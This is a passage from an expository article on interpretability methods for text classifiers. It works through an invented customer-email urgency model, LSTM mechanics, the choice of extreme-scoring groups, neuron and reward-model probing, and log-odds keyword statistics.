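# Methods for explaining which text features drive sequence model predictions

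## Sequence models and what it means for a word to drive a prediction

A sequence model is a machine-learning model whose input is an ordered series of tokens, such as the words of an email. Many sequence models return one number or label for the whole text. For example, a spam filter estimates how likely a message is to be junk, and a sentiment classifier sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The two main families are recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward, and transformers, which process all the tokens together and are the basis of today's large language models. Both learn from examples, so nobody writes down how much a given word should raise or lower the output, and the trained network holds that information only as large tables of numbers.

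People who build or audit sequence models often want to know which words and phrases the output depends on. Counting words is the obvious start, but it misleads easily. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of film reviews, where the name Spielberg is correlated with praise although the name itself expresses none. If "Spielberg" is common in the reviews that a model scores highly, the model may add to the score whenever the name appears, or it may respond only to the praise that appears with it. A word count can't distinguish between these two cases.

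### From text to a score

A program first cuts the text into tokens. Whole words are the natural unit, but they make an awkward vocabulary. In a University of Washington lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) note that Webster's dictionary has 500,000 words, that Merriam-Webster added 690 in September 2023, and that many words hardly ever occur. Most current models therefore use a fixed list of words and word pieces, so "misdelivered" may become two or three tokens. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. Words that appear in similar contexts, like "jacket" and "coat", have similar vectors.

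At each step, a simple recurrent network combines the current token's vector with the hidden state, a vector carried over from the previous step, to make a new hidden state. This state can in principle hold information from the very first word, but it mostly reflects recent ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, illustrate the problem with "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where "were" has to agree with the distant "flights" rather than the nearer "airline". They say the problem arises because the hidden state has to serve the current output while also storing information for later, and because the training signal tends to shrink towards zero as it passes back through many steps.

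The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases both problems with a second vector, the cell state, and a set of gates. In the notation of Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, with $x_t$ for the vector of token $t$, $h_t$ for the hidden state and $c_t$ for the cell state (both zero at the start), each step computes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
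f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= c_{t-1} \odot f_t + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ (unrelated to the score $f(x)$ below) multiplies the old cell state, so gate entries near 1 keep the old content and entries near 0 erase it. The candidate $g_t$ is new content computed from the current token and the previous hidden state. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell state, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state enters the hidden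 state at this step.

A word therefore has no fixed weight in an LSTM. Its direct contribution to the cell state, $i_t \odot g_t$, depends on $h_{t-1}$, and therefore on all the preceding words, and every later forget gate rescales it. If one entry of the forget gate stays at 0.95, about 8 percent of a word's direct contribution to the corresponding entry of the cell state remains after fifty more tokens. At 0.99, about 60 percent remains. A word that strongly affects the prediction when it appears in the last line of an email can have almost no effect in the first.

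After the last token, a final layer turns the hidden state $h_T$ into one number per class, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities. Some models instead average the hidden states of all the tokens, or run a second LSTM from right to left, because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, the final state reflects the end of a text more than its beginning. The score, written $f(x)$ for a text $x$, is the number before softmax. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), uses the same convention. The score is more practical than the probability because an edit that always changes the score by the same amount would barely change the probability in texts where the model was already near certainty. With two classes, a rise in the score from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while a rise from 4 to 6 lifts it only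 from 0.98 to just under 1.

A transformer starts from similar token vectors, with information about position added, but passes no state from one token to the next. In each layer, the network updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the other tokens' vectors, using weights it computes from the vectors themselves. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Information from the first word of an email can therefore reach the last word in one step, without passing through ninety-nine rounds of gates. A classifier computes its score from the final vector of one token or from an average over all of them. With a general-purpose language model, an analyst can ask whether the email is urgent and use the model's score for "yes" as the next token. In a transformer too, a word's effect depends on the words around it.

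### An invented example: 10,000 customer emails

In a hypothetical example, a company has trained an LSTM to score customer emails for urgency, using older emails that its staff had marked as urgent or not urgent. It now runs the model on 10,000 new emails, each about either billing or delivery. Every email is 100 words long, so length can't explain the differences in score. An analyst sorts the emails by score and sets aside the 500 highest and the 500 lowest, which gives 50,000 words in each group.

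Suppose the word "courier" is common in the 500 emails a model scores as most urgent and rare in the 500 it scores as least urgent. This is a difference between the two groups of emails. It doesn't establish which words within one email contribute to its score, or which edits to an email would change its score, so it isn't enough to conclude that the model uses "courier" as a sign of urgency.

Comparing the two groups addresses only the first of these. "Courier" may be more frequent at the top because people with delivery problems also write "by tomorrow" and "still waiting", and the model responds to those phrases. Topic would then be a confound, a property linked to both the word and the score, which can make the word look influential when it is not. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern on an imaginary forum where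 posts with a female icon get fewer likes. The icon might put readers off, but the users who choose it might also write more often about subjects that the forum's audience seldom likes.

The same survey gives a contrasting example. A classifier learns to detect a diagnosis from the notes of several hospitals, which differ in how often they see the condition and in how they write. It learns to put weight on formatting markers. These have no medical meaning, so their correlation with the diagnosis is spurious for the task, but the model still uses them. An analyst who removes "courier" from the list because it *ought* not to matter is therefore also making a mistake.

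Attribution methods give each token in a single email a share of the credit for the score. This gets closer to the computation, but a token's share doesn't measure how the score would change if the token changed. Sarpong and Commey list as a common misreading the belief that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for a large class of methods, those whose attributions add up to the difference between the score and a baseline average and which treat purely additive models feature by feature. For reasonably flexible models, such attributions cannot in general beat random guessing at whether the output rises, falls or stays flat when a feature changes. In a model with one feature, for example, the attribution must equal the score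 minus the baseline average, so it is zero wherever the two are equal, however steeply the score is climbing at that point. The proof covers continuous inputs, which include word vectors, but the experiments used tables and images, so they don't show how often text attributions go wrong in practice.

Editing tests the dependence directly. The analyst changes the feature, runs the model again and takes the difference:

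$$\text{effect} = f(x_{\text{edited}}) - f(x)$$

From here on, a feature *drives* a prediction if changing the feature, while keeping the rest of the text as fixed as possible, changes the score. Suppose an email scores 2.1. Replacing "courier" with "driver" leaves the score at 2.1, but replacing "by tomorrow" with "at some point" lowers it to 0.4. The deadline therefore drives this prediction, and "courier" does not, at least when the replacement is "driver".

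One problem with this definition is that a deletion can leave broken text unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how it treats ordinary emails. Another is that if an email contains two deadlines and either is enough for a high score, removing one changes nothing, although removing both would. Some features also can't be separated from the rest of the text. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of a concept, such as a job applicant's race, by the same subtraction. In their generated texts, however, changing one concept also alters whatever depends on it, so their figure includes indirect effects that a narrow edit would leave out. Even so, the edit is the right basis for defining "drive", because people mostly want explanations in order to know what the model would do with a different text. Bilodeau and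 colleagues also recommend running the model repeatedly once it is clear what one wants to know.

### Explaining the labels and explaining the model

The staff's urgent/not-urgent marks are labels, and the LSTM's scores are predictions. A word can be informative about the labels without affecting the predictions.

In the email example, suppose staff marked 80 percent of the older emails containing "courier" as urgent, compared with 30 percent of the rest. The word predicts the label well. But nearly all of those urgent emails also contained a deadline, and the network learned to use the deadlines. Replacing "courier" with "driver" leaves the score unchanged across many emails. "Courier" also predicts the *score*, because emails that contain it tend to have deadlines, even though the model doesn't use the word.

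When either of two features would predict the label, real networks can rely on just one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on images that stacked a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle, either of which indicated the label. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect, so the networks had used only the simpler feature, the digit. For text, Toker and colleagues built data in which demographic concepts affect the label by design. Models they had trained on such data could track those effects, but GPT-4o hardly reacted to the demographic changes. They suspect this is because OpenAI later trained it to avoid bias.

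Label statistics still have some value, because models often learn a word's association with a label. The SNLI dataset contains pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) report in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* that of the 2,381 training pairs containing the word "nobody", all but 13 are labeled "contradiction". They also found that transformers trained on SNLI were more accurate on pairs where such words came with their usual label than on pairs where they did not, by a margin far larger than chance would explain.

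Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested how heavily models rely on clues in only part of their input. A model given only the second sentence of each SNLI pair got 70 percent of the labels right, against 91 percent for a model given both. They then rewrote 300 first sentences so that the correct label changed, for instance by moving a girl and her ox from a green field to the Sahara, and left the second sentences alone. A model that relied on the second sentence would mostly have kept its old answer and failed. The model trained on both sentences was right between 42 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the direction of the change, while a simple word-counting model was right 16 percent of the time overall. This suggests that the second sentences did contain clues to the label, but that the model trained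 on both could usually override them.

Which features a network ends up using also depends on how much data it saw. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data. A predictor $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to describe, plus $D(p)$ excess bits for every one of the $N$ training labels, because its predictions are imperfect. A complex predictor then beats a simple one once

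$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{complex}}) - L(p_{\text{simple}})}{D(p_{\text{simple}}) - D(p_{\text{complex}})}$$

If the complex rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bit per label, it gives a shorter total description beyond 50,000 examples. In their experiments on coloured digits, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. If text models do the same, an explanation of last year's urgency model may not fit its successor, even if the company only added more training emails of the same kind.

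Sometimes an analyst cares about the labels rather than the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of one attribution method. The version that spreads credit among correlated features gave some to body mass index in a mortality model that never received it as an input. That is an error for someone debugging the model, but in a simulated search for genes that affect drug response, the same version recovered more of the true causes. A company can study the labels alone to learn what its *customers* find urgent, but it has to run the LSTM to learn what the LSTM responds to.

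### The order of work

The analyst needs a short list of candidates before editing the emails, because there are too many possible edits to test them all. Deleting each word of the 1,000 selected emails in turn takes only 100,000 runs of the model, which is manageable. But deleting every pair of words takes nearly five million runs, and trying every word of a 20,000-word vocabulary in every position takes two million runs per email. Most of the resulting texts would also be nonsense.

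The analyst compares the two groups of 500 emails, using statistical tests of word frequency and descriptions of tone or phrasing that single words miss. This yields candidate features, such as "courier", "by tomorrow", or perhaps a run of short sentences. The analyst then removes confounds, above all topic, by comparing delivery emails with delivery emails and billing emails with billing emails. For the remaining candidates, attribution within single emails shows which part of the text gets credit for the score, and whether that part is a word or a phrase. The analyst then edits the emails to determine whether each candidate drives the score. Finally, the analyst checks the explanation on emails from outside the 1,000, predicting how far each edit will move the score before running the model.

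## Choosing the high-scoring and low-scoring texts to compare

An analyst who sorts 10,000 emails by score and takes 500 from each end has already made several decisions. A poor decision can put a word on the candidate list, or keep it off, before any statistical test is run.

### Splitting by prediction, on unseen texts

The analyst sorts the emails by the model's scores rather than the staff's labels, because the aim is to explain the model. The two sortings differ more when the model is less accurate.

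Predictions and labels differed a great deal in work on basketball interviews. In *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players*, Oved, Feder and Reichart (2019) trained models on 1,337 pre-game interviews with 36 players. The models predicted whether a player would exceed his own recent average on each of seven measures, such as points or fouls. The best text-only model used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, to turn each question and its answer into a vector, and then took a weighted average of the vectors. Its accuracy over whole games was between 57.5 and 63.4 percent, depending on the measure. Oved and colleagues split the interviews by prediction because they wanted to interpret the model. Splitting by label would have put about four in ten interviews in the opposite group, because the model predicted those interviews wrongly.

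They also split only interviews held out of training. A large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, so splitting the training texts by prediction can be nearly the same as splitting them by label. Held-out texts avoid this problem, but there are fewer of them (a fifth of 1,337 interviews is about 267). In the email example, the analyst can use all 10,000 emails because none were used to train the model.

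Oved and colleagues compared the two groups using a topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of those sets. They fitted 36 topics to the training interviews and, for each measure, looked for the topic most associated with positive predictions. The top words included "aggressive", "defensively" and "guard" in the topic for fouls, and "fun", "star" and "enjoy" in the topic for points. The topics for the two measures of shooting distance had no obvious connection to the task. On six of the seven measures, the model's average confidence rose with the topic's share of the interview.

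The predictions are associated with the topics, but nobody edited an interview to see whether the prediction would change. Some players also gave many more interviews than others, so a topic may partly reflect which player is speaking.

The way they chose the topic is also flawed. They summed each topic's share over the positive predictions and subtracted its sum over the negative ones, which favours common topics when the groups differ in size. With 150 positive and 100 negative predictions, a topic that fills 20 percent of every interview scores 30 − 20 = 10. A topic that fills 6 percent of the positive interviews and 1 percent of the negative ones scores only 9 − 1 = 8, even though it is the one whose share differs between the groups. Comparing each topic's average share in the two groups avoids this problem.

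### Scores or probabilities

With two classes, exact probabilities and raw scores rank the emails the same way, but rounding the probabilities can create ties. If the company's system stores probabilities to three decimals, raw scores of 8 and 12 both become 1.000, and the "top 500" may be an arbitrary selection from a much larger group of tied emails.

With three or more classes, sorting by probability can give a different order from sorting by raw score, because the probability of "urgent" also depends on the scores for the other classes. Suppose the company adds the classes "complaint" and "other". An email that scores 6 for both "urgent" and "complaint" gets a probability of at most 0.5 for "urgent", while one that scores 4 for "urgent" and 0 for each of the others gets 0.96. Sorting by raw score finds texts with a lot of the features that raise the "urgent" score, while sorting by probability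 finds texts that the model separates cleanly from the other classes. Raw scores fit the question here better, but the analyst should check whether the top emails also score highly for another class.

### Where to cut

The usual cut-offs are the top and bottom 1, 5 or 25 percent. Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, worked out how much precision an analyst loses by comparing the two ends instead of fitting a straight line to all the data. Write $s$ for the score and $q$ for the share of texts in each group. Their variance formulas then give

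$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{q\,(\bar{s}_{\text{high}} - \bar{s}_{\text{low}})^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

An efficiency of 0.5 means that the comparison is as precise as a line fitted to half as many texts. A small $q$ widens the gap between the group averages but leaves fewer texts in each group. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives these values for the 10,000 emails:

| Share in each group | Emails in each group | Gap between group averages, in standard deviations | Efficiency |
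|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5.3 | 14% |
| 5% | 500 | 4.1 | 43% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 2.5 | 81% |

The best share of texts to take from each end is 27 percent for normally distributed scores and 33 percent for evenly spread ones. The best shares are 18 and 21 percent for the two long-tailed distributions that Gelman and Park tried. Feldt (1963), writing about test-question analysis, found that 27 percent is best only when the correlation is close to zero and that 20 percent is best when it is 0.4, although 27 percent remains highly efficient. By this standard, taking the top and bottom 1 percent is a poor choice, and even the example's 5 percent discards too much useful data.

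All of this assumes that a word's frequency changes linearly with the score, which often isn't true. Suppose "by tomorrow" appears in 60 of the 100 most urgent emails and nowhere else. In a top group of 2,500, it would appear in only 2.4 percent of emails, and an analyst could easily overlook it.

How many texts to compare also depends on how long each feature takes to measure. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, reviewed the same practice in psychology, where researchers test only the people with extreme scores. For a fixed number of people tested, extreme groups make a real effect easier to detect, but if the researchers already have data on everyone, discarding the middle usually makes it harder. For emails, this suggests using small extreme groups for features a person has to judge, such as tone, and the whole range for word counts, which a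 computer can produce for all 10,000 emails in seconds.

Preacher and colleagues also warn that extreme groups inflate standardized measures of effect size, so a large difference between the ends may correspond to a weak relationship overall. Their second warning is that group membership can be unstable. They simulated 1,000 people taking the same test twice, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two results, and only 76 percent of those in the top or bottom quarter the first time were in the same quarter the second time. At a correlation of 0.80, only 69 percent were. A trained network normally gives an email the same score every time, but retraining it from a different random start changes the scores, and the membership of narrower groups would change more. If an explanation is supposed to cover the company's method of building urgency models, and not just one trained network, the analyst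 should repeat the selection with a retrained copy.

### Average texts, length and repeats

A third group from the middle of the ranking is needed to tell which end is unusual. If "refund" appears in 2 percent of the top emails and 12 percent of the bottom ones, it may be unusually rare at the top or unusually common at the bottom. If 12 percent of 500 emails from the middle also contain "refund", the top is the unusual end, whereas if only 2 percent do, the bottom is.

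Including the middle group also reveals words that are common at both ends. For example, angry language might appear both in the most urgent emails and in long, low-scoring rants that ask for nothing. Comparing only the high-scoring and low-scoring emails would show no difference in angry language, although both groups contain more of it than ordinary emails.

The example's emails are all 100 words long, but real emails vary in length, which distorts the comparison. One very long email can supply most of the occurrences of a word in its group. Counting the emails that contain the word fixes that but creates another bias, because longer emails are more likely to contain any given word. A word that makes up one in 200 words of running text will appear in about 39 percent of 100-word emails and 86 percent of 400-word emails. If the high-scoring emails are longer, almost every word will seem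 to be associated with urgency. The analyst can compare emails of similar length, but should first check whether length is related to the score, because the model may use length as a feature and matching on it would hide that.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. If a retailer's automatic reminder appears forty times in the 500 highest-scoring emails, every word in it looks typical of urgent emails, although the forty copies are only one example. Quoted replies and standard signatures have the same effect on a smaller scale. The analyst can fix this by keeping one copy of each duplicated text and reporting how many were removed, since the model gave all of them high scores.

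### The same neuron in different collections

Everything so far has taken the 10,000 emails as given. The choice of collection can matter more than the cut-off, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered when they tried to work out what single neurons in BERT respond to. They used the version of BERT that had received no further training for a particular task. It gives each sentence a final vector of 768 numbers, and a neuron here is one position in that vector. They ran four collections through the model:

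- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset that draws on Wikipedia
- 203,736 other sentences from Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

Researchers read the ten sentences in each collection that gave each neuron its highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song means. Those from the question-answering data were about historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels were about characters pulling things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who read only one collection would have formed a neat but probably wrong explanation of the neuron.

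They then checked how common this was. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 numbers), or random sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the 25 neuron sets, 82 percent of the 33 random-direction sets, and 14 percent of the 29 sets of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

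The result for random directions is the strongest reason to treat a clear theme among a neuron's top ten sentences as weak evidence of what the neuron represents. There is no reason to expect a random mixture of 768 numbers to stand for a concept, yet its top sentences looked as meaningful as a neuron's.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three causes. First, the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the highest values in each come from different kinds of sentence. Second, sentences about similar things lie close together within a region, so the neighbours of the top sentence tend to score highly too. As evidence, they measured how similar the top sentences were to each other, relative to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. This measure was higher for directions where annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than for the others (0.010), though both figures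 are low on a scale from 0 to 1. Third, people see patterns too readily. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

A few outlier sentences also filled many of the top-ten lists. In the Quora data, the 1 percent of sentences farthest from the rest made up 48 percent of all top-ten entries. The illusion persisted when the team removed them, so outliers can't fully explain it.

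An urgency score is more trustworthy than a random direction because training has tied it to the labels. But it is also a weighted sum of the numbers in a final vector, so texts with nearby vectors still tend to get similar scores. Emails about couriers probably have nearby vectors, so if a few score highly because of their deadlines, other courier emails are likely to score highly too. This is another way "courier" can become common in the top group without driving any score.

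Most relationships between a neuron and a word that an analyst finds in one collection of texts will not appear in all the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal bands by a neuron's value and tested whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single collection, it did for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. The pattern held in all four collections for only 1.9 percent of pairs, but that is still far more than chance, so some relationships are general.

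They recommend testing explanations on several datasets. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that uses language models to describe neurons with more than one meaning, draws its high-activation examples from chatbot conversations and web pages. Pooling the sources gives wider coverage, but also keeping a separate list for each source makes it easier to notice when the lists differ. The company in the example could sort this year's emails and last year's separately, or those from two countries.

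### Building texts instead of finding them

Text collections contain only texts that people wrote, which have grammar and familiar word combinations whether or not the model uses them. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried constructing the input instead. They studied two recurrent networks trained on 566,435 picture captions, one to predict the next word of the caption and the other to predict visual features of the picture. For each chosen neuron, they looked for the five-word input with the highest activation, both by searching the captions and by optimization.

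Optimization is awkward with text because a word can't change by a small amount. Adjusting the word vectors directly gave vectors that resembled no real word. The method that worked replaces each of the five words with weights over the whole vocabulary, feeds the network the weighted average of the word vectors, and repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that raises the activation. Random noise and a gradually changed setting push each set of weights towards a single word.

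The optimized inputs produced reliably higher activations than the best captions. For one neuron in the visual network, the best caption fragment was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4. The optimized input was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (the misspelling is in the network's vocabulary), with an activation of 64.5. Unlike the caption fragment, it has no function words such as "a" and "and". Poerner and colleagues found the same pattern across the visual network and concluded that the network seems to ignore function words. In the next-word network, optimized inputs sometimes did include function words just before the predicted word, as in "under an" before "umbrella". For a neuron for the word "race", a search of the captions suggested that it responded to horse racing, but the optimized input also included motorcycles.

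"Ignore" may be slightly too strong. The optimized input has only five places, so a word that raises the activation a lot will displace one that raises it a little. Function words could therefore have a small effect and still not appear. The optimized input is also gibberish, which raises the same doubt as the broken text that a deletion can leave. The two kinds of example are most useful together, because optimization suggests which parts of a real example could be removed with little effect on the activation, and editing the real example can test this.

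### Scoring every possible answer

For very short texts, the analyst can score every possible text instead of collecting or optimizing examples. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use it in training to steer the chatbot towards responses people prefer. The team asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Average scores ranged from about −30 for one model to 17 for another, so the team compared the models by how they ranked the tokens.

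Two models from the same developer gave quite different lists. The one built on Gemma ranked forms of "love" and "wonder" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, and its lowest-ranked entries were mostly fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The team suspects this is a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful responses.

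Three other findings bear on how to choose extremes:

- **The two ends were not mirror images.** Most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher, so the scores separated good answers more finely than bad ones. In a distribution like this, the bottom 5 percent can lie close to the average.
- **"Worst" was not the reverse of "best".** When the team asked for the worst thing ever, many tokens that had scored low as the best thing scored low again. A low score can mean that an answer is unsuitable for the question, rather than that it is the opposite of a good one.
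- **Common words tended to score higher.** With the emotional tone of the words held constant, the effect was clear in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

Variants of the same word also fill the top ranks of the lists. The 22 highest-scoring tokens for the Llama-based model are only eleven different words, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.

Exhaustive search doesn't depend on what a collection happened to contain, so the top answer is certain to be the best of its length. Few collections of ordinary answers would have included the code fragments. But the result still depends on the question, and the 2025 work used only three versions of it for the full vocabulary. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 54 versions and scored standard lists of value words. Llama-based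 models again favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The team then trained its own reward models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the underlying language model, and the difference appeared again. This is evidence that the underlying model causes the difference, which the ranked lists alone could not provide. It took roughly 100,000 human comparisons or more to make the difference largely disappear.

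The method is practical only for very short texts because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With 256,000 tokens, there are about 66 billion two-token answers. At 10,000 answers per second, scoring them all would take 76 days, and scoring all three-token answers would take about 53,000 years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimization method that swaps one token at a time, with gradients to suggest the swaps. It found high-scoring strings, many of them ungrammatical, but it can't guarantee that they are the highest-scoring ones.

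There are far too many possible 100-word emails to score them all, but an analyst can score every word in the vocabulary at a single position. Ranking every possible replacement for "courier", for example, is feasible, but the ranking holds only for that position in that email.

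## Testing which words separate the two groups

After choosing two groups of emails, each containing 50,000 words, the analyst tests which words are more frequent in one group than chance would explain. Linguists call this keyword analysis. Different statistics for this test can rank the same words in nearly opposite orders.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compares the words that Democrats and Republicans used in US Senate speeches about abortion in 1999 and 2000. It reduces words to stems, so "baby" and "babies" both count as "babi". The debate is familiar enough that readers can tell whether a list of partisan words makes sense.

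The obvious measure is the difference in proportions, a word's share of one party's speech minus its share of the other's. By this measure, "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one, which also included "of", "not" and "be". These words are on the lists because they are common. In the email example, a word that makes up 5 percent of all text occurs about 2,500 times in each group, and chance alone typically makes the two counts differ by about 70. For a word that occurs about five times in each group, chance typically makes the counts differ by about 3.

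Many analysts respond by first deleting function words such as "the" and "of". Monroe and colleagues object that this would delete "her", which has obvious political content in a debate about abortion. It would also leave "Senate" on the Democratic list, where it appears only because senators say it so often. In the emails, a standard deletion list might remove "now" and "not".

Ratios have the opposite problem of favoring obscure words. The odds of a word are its share of the text divided by the share of all other words, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Republicans' odds of using "babi" were 5.4 times the Democrats', which is informative, but their odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high. Taking the logarithm makes the measure symmetrical between the parties, but the most extreme words are still obscure ones, such as "bankruptci" and "Chines". "Bankruptci"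 was relevant to the debate because a Democratic senator wanted to stop clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to avoid fines, but it is hardly the main difference between the parties. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences doesn't help much, because the words just above the minimum then dominate the list.

### The log-odds ratio and its z-score

Monroe and colleagues fix both problems by dividing the log-odds ratio by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. For a word $w$, with H for the high-scoring group and L for the low-scoring group, the log-odds ratio is

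$$
\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w^H+\alpha_w}{n^H+\alpha_0-y_w^H-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y_w^L+\alpha_w}{n^L+\alpha_0-y_w^L-\alpha_w}
$$

Here $y_w^H$ and $y_w^L$ are the word's counts in the two groups, and $n^H$ and $n^L$ are the groups' total word counts. The logarithm is natural. $\alpha_w$ comes from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution that describes the word shares the analyst expects before seeing the counts. The prior adds $\alpha_w$ imaginary occurrences of the word to each group, so no count is zero. $\alpha_0$ is the sum of $\alpha_w$ over the vocabulary. A positive $\delta_w$ means the word is more frequent in the high-scoring emails.

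The variance of this estimate, and the z-score, are approximately

$$
\sigma^2(\delta_w)\approx\frac{1}{y_w^H+\alpha_w}+\frac{1}{y_w^L+\alpha_w},\qquad z_w=\frac{\delta_w}{\sigma(\delta_w)}
$$

The smaller count contributes most to the variance, so a word's standard error is small only if the word occurs reasonably often in both groups. If the model's assumptions hold, a word with no real difference between the groups has a 5 percent chance of a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96.

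Suppose the emails contain 8,000 different words, and the analyst sets $\alpha_w$ to 0.01 for each, so $\alpha_0$ is 80. "Immediately" occurs 90 times in the high-scoring group and 30 times in the low-scoring one. Its log-odds ratio is log(90.01 / 49,989.99) − log(30.01 / 50,049.99), or 1.10. The standard error is the square root of 1/90.01 + 1/30.01, or 0.21, and dividing gives a z-score of about 5.2. The same calculation for two other words gives:

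| Word | High-scoring group | Low-scoring group | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subpoena | 4 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| invoice | 600 | 150 | 1.40 | 15.3 |
| immediately | 90 | 30 | 1.10 | 5.2 |

"Subpoena" ranks first by log-odds ratio and last by z-score. Its log-odds ratio of 6.0 means its estimated odds are about 400 times higher in the high-scoring group, but that figure is almost entirely due to the choice of 0.01 as the smoothing constant. With 0.5, the odds would be only nine times higher. "Invoice" ranks first by z-score, although this may only reflect how many billing emails each group contains.

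When the prior is this small, the z-score understates the difference for words that are missing from one group. A word that occurs 40 times in the high-scoring emails and never in the low-scoring ones gets a z-score of only 0.8, and 600 occurrences would raise it only to 1.1. The variance formula assumes that both counts are much larger than the prior, which is false when one of them is zero. These words therefore need a separate check, because they could include some of the best candidates.

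In the Senate speeches, the z-score produced much more sensible lists. Republican words concerned the baby and the details of the procedure, and Democratic words concerned the woman and her right to choose. Some function words, including "the", "of" and "my", were still too prominent.

### What the prior should contain

An informative prior reduces the function-word problem. Instead of adding the same amount to every word, the analyst adds more to words that are common in some background collection:

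$$
\alpha_w=\alpha_0\times\frac{\text{count of } w \text{ in the background}}{\text{total words in the background}}
$$

The analyst chooses $\alpha_0$, and a larger value pulls the two groups' estimates closer together. Monroe and colleagues took the background from Senate speeches on all topics and set $\alpha_0$ to the equivalent of 500 words per party per day. In the Republican top 20, "aliv", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessari" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be".

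Because the background was wider than the topic under study, the prior barely changed the counts for "infant", which is rare in Senate speech as a whole, but added a large amount to the counts for "the", which is common everywhere. If the background has the same subject as the two groups, the prior shrinks common topic words as much as function words. For example, *X-Blocks* (2026), which studies explanations of what automated vehicles do, uses its own full collection as the background.

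The emails can show the difference. Suppose $\alpha_0$ is 50,000, and "the" makes up 5 percent of both possible backgrounds. "Invoice" occurs 7,500 times per million words in the company's emails but only 10 times per million in general English. For "immediately" the rates are 1,200 and 100, and for "subpoena" they are 20 and 5. The z-scores are then:

| Word | Counts, high and low | Prior of 0.01 per word | Prior from the company's emails | Prior from general English |
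|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2,600 and 2,400 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| invoice | 600 and 150 | 15.3 | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| immediately | 90 and 30 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| subpoena | 4 and 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

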